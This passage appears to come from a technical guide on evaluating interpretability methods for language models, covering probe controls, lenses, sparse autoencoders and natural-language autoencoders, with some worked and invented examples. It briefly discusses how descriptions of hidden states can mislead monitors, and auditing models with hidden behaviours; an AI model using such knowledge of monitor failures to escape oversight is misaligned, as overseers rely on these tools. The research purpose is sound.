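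Finally, the team scores the probe once on the test set. It reports accuracy alongside the share of the larger class, since a probe that always answers "sound" gets 95% if 95% of the questions are sound. AUROC doesn't have this problem. Both scores need a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation between questions from the same template. Suppose each template supplies $m$ of the $n$ test questions, and the probe's successes on two questions from one template have correlation $\rho$. The test set then gives about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent questions. In a hypothetical test set with 1,000 questions, 50 templates and $\rho = 0.2$, that is 208 questions, and the 95% interval around an accuracy of 81% is about 5 points either way, instead of the 2 points it would be if all 1,000 questions were independent. The bootstrap also works for AUROC. The team draws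 whole templates at random with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this at least a thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the scores.

### Control tasks and selectivity

With enough training data, a probe may learn the task on its own and use the hidden state only to identify the current word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a control task that they could solve only by memorising. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

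They took hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, tuned for selectivity | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, tuned for selectivity | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the layer mostly added capacity to memorise. Tuning the probe meant making its weight matrices much smaller, which barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not make the probes with hidden layers more selective on this task.

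Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, and that the probe used it.

Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The design has to fit what the probe could memorise. Barez and colleagues describe a control task loosely as random labels on the inputs, but if every example gets its own random label, the probe can learn nothing that applies to the test set and will score at chance. The labels have to stay constant within some group. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the group is a position in the model's written reasoning.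 The probes predicted which hidden states would succeed when copied into another run of the model. Early positions succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could beat chance just by working out the position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for their results.

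However, selectivity reflects more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model for the label. This method scored 74.48% on the control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone, and Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real task shows that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, so the hidden states must matter too. Selectivity is best for comparing probes on the same layer, and harder to interpret across layers or models.

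### Counting the bits

Accuracy also hides how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as the length of a message. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. For the first block, the sender uses a code that treats all $K$ labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length in bits is

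$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov trained on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, and kept roughly doubling. A probe that does well after few examples gives a short message. They also used a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two agreed closely.

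On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on part of speech and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random tags. The second code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, a more than fivefold difference in effort that was not apparent from the six-point gap in accuracy. On the word embeddings below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still needed the longer code (267 kilobits against 163). Accuracy wrongly ranked the random tags as easier in 8 of 10 probe designs, and description length did so in none. Description length also varied less across random seeds, whereas changing the seed could reverse which of the first and second layers had the higher accuracy.

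Description length is a good measure when the concern is that a probe needs a lot of data or many weights. It does not detect a flawed dataset. If the contractors' style reveals which premises are false, a probe will learn that style from a few examples and the description will be very short.

### What the input words already give away

Even a selective, fairly tested probe may be accurate because of the words in the input. The easiest check is to fit the same logistic regression to a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. If the word "Chemistry" appears mostly in false-premise questions, this baseline will use it to identify them.

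A second check is to run the probe on the model's input embeddings, $h_0$. For a whole text, the team should average the embeddings over all tokens. The last token may be just a question mark, so its embedding alone would be too weak a baseline to be useful.

Pimentel and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They apply a function $c$ that strips the context from a word's vector $R$ and leaves only the identity of the word, and define the gain for a property $T$ as

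$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

Comparing BERT with context-free embeddings shows how much the context adds. BERT did better on the grammatical relation between two words in every language analysed, but it held at most an estimated 12% more information about that relation.

A third check uses the same architecture with random weights. An untrained network still mixes information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised everything above them. When a probe classified the relation between two words, such as an instrument and its user, its accuracy was 55.8% on the embeddings, 69.1% on the first random layer and 75.2% on the first trained layer. Random mixing therefore accounted for about two thirds of the trained layer's gain over the embeddings, or about half when measured by description length.

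*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. The paper says that interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that break a hidden state into features), have similarly produced spurious findings in random networks. It proposes treating a finding as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a test against an explicit alternative, such as a network whose computation is random.

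The test is simple. The team repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold. With 100 it is 0.0099.

Méloux and colleagues ran three such tests with 100 random networks each. In the first, they probed BERT for the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. This is probably because they averaged the vectors over each sentence. Even in a random network, such an average reflects which words occur, which helps a lot in predicting sentiment. The margin over the random networks also grew in the later layers, so they might have found a real difference with a larger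 sample. When they probed for part of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

The third test concerned the well-known result that language models hold something like a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues predicted the coordinates of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160m, this time keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better, and the difference was clearly significant at the end of the network. So the trained layers add some information about location, but most of it is already in the embeddings of the place names. Pythia-160m is very small, and the layers of larger models may add more.

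Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the trained layers matter, so researchers should report which they did. For large models, Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives that take less compute, including reinitialising a single block and randomly rotating the hidden states. Rotation is no use for the probe in this section if the team retrains it afterwards, because the probe's weights can rotate in the same way without changing the penalty, and the score stays the same. The paper calls passing a randomisation test a low bar, because many incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

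### Shuffled labels and new test sets

To check the procedure, the team shuffles the labels across the questions and repeats every step, including the choice of layer and penalty. Test accuracy should then be at chance. If it is higher, the procedure has a flaw, such as test questions in the training set or a layer chosen by its test score. This control does not detect near-duplicate questions with the same true label, because shuffling gives them unrelated labels. It also does not show whether the real labels correlate with style or topic.

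The team also needs to test the probe on new questions written by other people, preferably real users, and labeled by people who had no part in building the first dataset. A fall in accuracy is normal and hard to interpret by itself, since the new questions may be harder. The team therefore has to test the baselines on the same questions. If the probe falls from 81% to 70% and the bag-of-words baseline from 76% to 65%, the hidden states still have a five-point advantage. This test is especially important for probes of truthfulness and deception, because their training examples are often artificial.

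### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that are both accurate and selective, and in their experiments these were mostly linear. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend the simplest probe that works, because a complex one may itself compute the property. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend the most accurate probe, however complex.

Their argument rests on an inequality. Let $\mathrm{H}(T)$ be the uncertainty about the property and $\mathrm{H}_q(T \mid R)$ the average loss of a probe $q$ on new examples. Then

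$$I(T;R) \ \ge\ \mathrm{H}(T) - \mathrm{H}_q(T \mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information the representation contains about a property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn to predict the property from what the representation contains.

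Each side is right about a different claim. If the team claims only that layer 20 contains information about false premises, it should use the best probe it can train. But the injectivity theorem makes that claim nearly trivial for anything the prompt determines.

A claim that a property is easier to read at layer 20 than in the output can rest on linear probes or a larger family, but it needs to say which, because a larger family may find no difference where a linear one finds a big one. Hewitt and Liang's work on grammatical links between words shows that linear probes are not always the right choice. Even after tuning for selectivity, the best probe with hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best probe without them.

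A linear probe has the practical advantage of giving an experimenter a direction to remove from the hidden state, to test whether the model uses the property. No probe of any size shows that people understand the layer.

A team that wants a working filter can tune the probe's capacity like any other setting, using validation data that resemble real use. If the filter keeps working on new users' questions, low selectivity is not a reason to reject it.

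### A 92% probe under examination

In this invented example, the team has 5,000 questions from 250 templates, and half of the questions rest on a false premise. The team didn't write them in pairs, and each template produces questions of only one class. A linear probe on layer 20 scores 92% on a random split. The team then runs the controls and tunes every baseline as carefully as the probe.

| Input to the linear probe | Test questions | Accuracy |
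|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | Random split | 92% |
| Layer 20, with shuffled labels | Random split | 50% |
| Layer 20, with one random label per template | Random split | 89% |
| Layer 20 | 1,000 from unseen templates | 81% |
| Averaged input embeddings | 1,000 from unseen templates | 75% |
| Bag of words | 1,000 from unseen templates | 76% |
| Layer 20 of 100 random-weight networks | 1,000 from unseen templates | 73% on average, 77% at most |
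| Layer 20 | 600 from real users | 70% |
| Bag of words | 600 from real users | 65% |

The shuffled-label test reveals no fault in the procedure. The control task is more worrying because selectivity is only 3 points, which means the probe could have reached almost all of its 92% accuracy by memorising templates. It can't do that on unseen templates, where its accuracy falls 11 points to 81%. It still beats all 100 random networks, which gives $\hat p = 1/101$, or about 0.01. Its lead over the bag of words has shrunk to 5 points and is uncertain, because the test set has only 50 templates.

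The users' questions are a better test of whether the probe beats the bag of words because they are independent of one another. As before, half of them rest on a false premise. The probe is right and the bag of words wrong on 90 questions, and the reverse is true on 60. The difference is 30 of 600 questions, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{150}/600$, or 2 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points.

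The team's probe initially scored 42 points above guessing, but the evidence now supports a lead of only about 5 points over counting words. The team can say that false premises are somewhat easier for a linear classifier to detect from layer 20 than from the words of the question. It hasn't yet compared the layer with the model's answer, so it can't say that the hidden states reveal anything beyond the output.

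## Putting hidden states into words without reading too much into them

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot answered an English question in Russian may not know which property to label, and would rather read the hidden state as text. Several tools can turn a hidden state into a list of words, labelled features or a paragraph of English. These tools produce readable output from almost any vector, so being readable is no evidence that a translation is right.

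### Reading a middle layer through the output matrix

The simplest tool is the logit lens. It skips the layers above $\ell$ and passes the hidden state straight to the model's own output layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The method needs no training, and it works as long as the same direction in the residual stream represents the same word at every depth. That is a fair assumption near the top of the network, because each layer only adds to a running sum, but it often fails lower down.

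The logit lens can misread a middle layer, as an invented model with two numbers per hidden state and a two-word vocabulary shows. The output matrix has the row $(1, 0)$ for "Paris" and $(0, 1)$ for "Rome". A middle layer stores Paris as $(0, 2)$, and a later layer adds $(2, -2)$, so the last hidden state is $(2, 0)$. If we ignore normalisation of the hidden states, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to the middle layer's hidden state, so it gives "Rome" a probability of 0.88 instead.

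The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring this distribution as close as possible to the model's actual next-token distribution, on average over ordinary text. In the toy model, $A_\ell$ would come to swap the two numbers, and the middle layer would correctly decode to "Paris".

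This training target can cause its own error. Suppose the middle layer also holds a third number, which is 1 whenever the prompt mentions France and which nothing later in the network uses. "Paris" often follows such prompts, so the tuned lens can learn to turn the third number into "Paris". The lens would then predict the output well while misrepresenting what the layer holds. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report a problem of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output, and they found even the plain logit lens more useful for inspecting the computation.

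Prompts that break the usual pattern can expose misleading lens outputs. If the lens ranks "Paris" first at layer 15 for "The largest port in France is", but the model then answers "Marseille", the lens has probably picked up the mention of France rather than an answer in progress. Questions with a known intermediate result also help, because a lens that describes the layer accurately should list that result before the answer.

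### Words the model is disposed to produce

Gurnee and colleagues built a third lens from causes instead of correlations. If someone nudges the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the last layer's hidden states change at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the size of each change. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t' \ge t$:

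$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the toy model, the third number drops out because nudging it has no effect on the output. A Jacobian from one prompt combines the model's general tendency to produce a word with how it is using that word in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. So the top of the list contains words that this hidden state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations verbalizable.

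In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then used a lens to read the hidden states as words at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the top word was "edly", the next token to copy. The calculation was not visible in the output distribution. Without the instruction to calculate, the target words almost never appeared in the lens.

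To test whether the lens directions affect the model's answers, researchers asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

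A second, more informative version of the experiment used a vector for each concept, computed without the lens from prompts of the form "Tell me about soccer", and split it into a part that 16 lens directions could build and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping along the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%. The lens seems to find the small part of a representation that governs what the model can report. The paper compares this part to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but the swap results don't depend on that comparison, and the paper takes no position on whether models experience anything.

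The lens leaves out much of what is in the hidden states. Across the middle layers, the lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states, and the model may be using a concept even if the word for it is missing from the list. In one test, the model had to continue a passage where grammar required an adjective. It produced one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When the model was instead asked which part of speech would come next, the word appeared at three positions in the same passage. Concepts that take several tokens to write are also hard to find, and in roughly the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise.

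A word that appears in the lens can also mislead. Telling the model to ignore a concept raised the concept above its near-zero baseline, and merely mentioning it could raise it nearly as much as telling the model to concentrate on it. So finding "deception" in the lens shows little if the prompt mentions deception. The team should compare the reading with one from a harmless prompt that contains the same word.

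### Sparse autoencoders and how their features get labels

A lens can only translate into the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary from the hidden states. The idea behind it, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap, and only a few are active at any moment. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

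$$f = \max\big(0,\ W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b.$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The columns need a fixed length because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest activations.

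The output for one token might be "feature 811 at 4.2, feature 20,417 at 2.9" and a few dozen more (invented numbers). These numbers have no meaning until someone labels the features. Usually a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they share. A dictionary can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced a pipeline that writes the labels automatically, along with five new ways to score them. To score a label, researchers usually give it to a second model with some new texts, and that model predicts where the feature will be active.

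*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses two gaps in this procedure. Training rewards only reconstruction, so features that nobody can read would score just as well as readable ones. And a label can predict a feature's activity by naming something that only correlates with what the feature responds to, so the label may fail on different data.

A third gap comes from looking only at the strongest activations. In an invented example, a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 text snippets. The 50 strongest are all about wine, so the feature gets the label "wine". Of the other 950, only 240 are about wine, and the rest describe coffee, perfume and other things with a smell. A test on the 50 strongest snippets would score the label at 100%, but it fits only 29% of all the snippets on which the feature is active. If the sample contains 2,000 snippets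 about wine, the feature is inactive on 1,710 of them.

### Sensible features in the wrong places

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT. They searched several text collections for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions. Within one collection, the top sentences often shared a clear pattern, but in another collection the same neuron showed a different, equally clear pattern. A researcher who searched only one collection would have labeled the neuron confidently and had no reason to doubt the label.

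Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and on the trained versions, then had a language model label and score the features. The scores were similar for the random and trained networks. As in the probing experiments on random networks, the identity of each token survives the random layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on the word "wine", and the label "the word wine" will predict very well when that feature is active. So a high average label score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned to compute. Features that respond to more than particular tokens are better candidates for that.

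Another check is to retrain the sparse autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed and see whether the feature reappears. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, and a feature that disappears after retraining is a weak basis for a claim about the model.

Other studies in 2025 tested whether the features help with a task. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on the raw hidden states, under conditions that ought to favour the features, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled training data. The features gave no consistent advantage over well-chosen plain baselines. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes on sparse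 features, and the team moved effort away from sparse autoencoders. *AxBench*, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, compared methods for detecting known concepts and for steering a model towards them. For detection, sparse autoencoders did worse than using the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept. For steering, they did worse than writing an instruction in the prompt.

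The fairest reply is that all three comparisons start from a concept with labelled examples, which gives an advantage to a probe trained on those labels, since the autoencoder never saw them. The autoencoder's dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody would have thought to label. I think this reply is right, but it means a team may claim a feature found by browsing only as a hypothesis. If the team later wants a detector, it should collect labels and train an ordinary probe.

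### Models trained to describe hidden states

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. To make training data, researchers give a model an instruction, such as "work quantum mechanics into your replies", and record hidden states from the conversation that follows. They pair each hidden state with a question whose answer follows from the instruction. The oracle learns to answer the question from the hidden state, without access to the conversation.

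In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and became wary of them. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Some oracles had first been trained to reproduce the text before a hidden state, and on one test they kept reproducing text instead of answering the question. The training was minimal and used a single narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may have fewer of these faults.

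Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the hidden state replaces one token's embedding, and writes four or five short descriptive snippets. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to $\ell$, reads this description. A learned linear map plus a constant then turns its last hidden state into an estimate $\hat h$ of the original vector.

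Both copies train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

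where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average.

This objective does not require readable English. Early training runs that started from plain copies of the model were unstable, and some produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the preceding text, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

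### Good reconstruction from a false description

Anthropic, where most of this work took place, says in its announcement that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the hidden state encodes. Researchers instead measure how well the vector can be reconstructed from the description. Šekrst and Geld object that this tests only whether the description identifies the vector. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is anxious" for every medical question and for nothing else. The reconstructor learns to associate these words with medical questions and rebuilds the vector well, even if the hidden state has nothing to do with anxiety.

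Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction fell only slightly, so the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the test can't detect the false claim about anxiety, because a paraphrase such as "the user is worried" would work just as well for reconstruction.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft that covers one released autoencoder, tested whether descriptions that identify a hidden state also describe it accurately. It scored each description by how closely the reconstructor could recover the hidden state from it. In all 320 comparisons, the hidden state's own description led to a closer reconstruction than a description taken from another conversation. But when one claim in each description was replaced with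 a false one, the original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. The standard error was 6.7 points over 35 cases, which puts the result about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The test assumes that the original descriptions are true, but their details are often wrong, which may have lowered the score.

An FVE also needs a baseline. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their autoencoders, which was given twelve neighbouring hidden states, reached about 0.8 and quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text. At least for that model, an FVE of 0.8 is therefore much less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

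Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, and many turn out to be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model split the descriptions into claims and compare each with the text. Claims about broad themes were true most often, followed by names and then alleged quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These results don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against the text.

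### Where a fluent description can come from

Even when a description is correct, little of it may come from the hidden state. Some of it may come from the warm start instead. The prompt for the summaries used there told Claude to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it read the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". When a verbalizer later writes that the model expects a certain continuation, it may be repeating phrasing it learned from those summaries.

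The words in a description can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The documents described a fictional Oxford study, and some descriptions named it, even on generic prompts. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so the study was in its own weights too. Verbalizers for a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the hidden state played some part. A more direct control would be to give the same verbalizer hidden states from the ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the study still came up as often, the words would be coming from the verbalizer.

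A hidden state carries much of the preceding text, so a capable describing model can also draw conclusions from that text that the original model never drew. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen answers mathematics problems without written reasoning, and a judge decides whether any of five descriptions names a plausible method. The describing model could pass this test by recognising the type of problem and guessing the usual method.

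Each of these sources has a control.

| Suspected source | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed prompt | Insert the average hidden state, or a random vector of the same length | The claim still appears |
| The question put to an oracle | Ask the opposite question, and ask about things that can't be there | The oracle agrees with both versions |
| The describing model's knowledge | Insert hidden states from a model without the trait | The claim appears as often |
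| Inference from the text | Train the same describing model on the text instead of the hidden state | It makes the claim just as accurately |
| A private code | Paraphrase the description before reconstruction | Reconstruction gets much worse |

The fourth control is the most demanding and the most relevant to anyone who claims that hidden states add something beyond the text.

### What better training has achieved

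Bazzani and Mossing make the best case so far for natural language autoencoders. They prompted Qwen3-8B to predict a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 phrasings in total. For almost all of the phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its hidden states than when given the text itself. The hidden states evidently held information that Qwen couldn't output when asked directly.

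It is less clear how much of the gain came from the hidden states. The verbalizer had trained on descriptions of 100,000 documents written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and this may have trained it to identify things that plain Qwen misses. The fourth control in the table would separate the effect of this training from that of the hidden states. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a better model could get information from the text that was missing from Qwen's answers.

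They also built an improved verbalizer, which receives hidden states from layers 8 to 35 and a weighted summary of earlier positions, instead of one vector. For the final 50 rounds of training, a judge rewarded claims that matched the text and penalised false ones. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other scores held up, though the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions grew vague, which made them less likely to be wrong.

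Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the scores for mathematical methods and for the period of a book fell, while reconstruction kept improving. A team that picks its verbalizer by FVE may therefore pick one that is worse at putting hidden states into words.

Descriptions of hidden states don't need to be as accurate when they are used for discovery. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, and false details did little harm because the researchers could check their suspicion against the training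 data. Reading hidden states does not always lead to such discoveries. In *AuditBench*, a set of models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave an auditing agent little benefit.

### A blind test for a label

The same procedure can test whether a feature label, a word from a lens or a recurring claim in a description predicts where the signal occurs.

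1. Write down the label and its limits before looking at any test data. "Wine" has to say whether it includes grapes, and whether a single mention is enough.
2. Collect new texts, some from the source used for labelling and some from elsewhere, as a guard against the illusion in BERT.
3. Sample the whole range of activation, including weak activations and zero. Add near misses, such as texts about beer, and texts about wine on which the feature is silent.
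4. Give a judge only the label and the texts, in random order, and ask where the feature will be active. The judge shouldn't see the activations or the examples behind the label.
5. Repeat this with labels borrowed from other features, and with features from a random-weight network, to see what score a wrong or trivial label gets.
6. Convert the results to the frequencies of real text.

A judge can seem much more reliable on a balanced test set than it is on real texts. Suppose it correctly picks out 90% of the texts on which a feature is active and wrongly picks 5% of the others. If the test set has equal numbers of each, about 95% of the judge's picks are right. But if the feature is active on only 1% of real texts, then out of 10,000 texts the judge picks 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15% of its picks are right.

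A paragraph-long description makes several claims at once, so the team should separate them and write a false alternative to each that is just as specific and fluent. Someone who has the text can check claims about it directly. To test a claim about the model's reasoning, the judge should predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt, once with the description and once with the original prompt alone.

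The report should give the number of features or descriptions the team examined, all of their scores and some typical failures, because twelve clean features from a dictionary of 65,000 are weak evidence about the rest.

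## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A feature label that passes such a blind test, or a probe that beats all its baselines, can still identify something that has no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### A readable number that does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes in a number $x$ and computes three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is

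$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3,$$

which equals $x$.

In this network, a probe's score doesn't predict how changing the value it reads would affect the output. A probe can read $x$ perfectly from either $h_1$ or $h_3$. Overwriting $h_1$ changes nothing, because its weight in the output is zero, but with an input of 1, setting $h_3$ to 5 makes the output 5. A probe on $h_2$ learns nothing, because $h_2$ is always zero, yet setting it to 1 would add 2 to the output.

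### Removing a property

Suppose the team with the false-premise probe wants to know whether the model uses what the probe found at layer 20. The simplest test is to remove the probe's direction. If the probe's weights are $w$, the team takes the unit vector $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$ and subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v = (I - vv^\top)\,h.$$

The remaining layers then run on $h'$, and the team compares the answers with the usual ones. Zero may be an unusual value for $v^\top h$. If $v^\top h$ is normally around 10, it is better to subtract $v^\top(h-\bar h)\,v$ from $h$, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, so that every question gets the same, typical value.

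A new probe will often find the property again in other directions. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeats the removal:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier's weights use.
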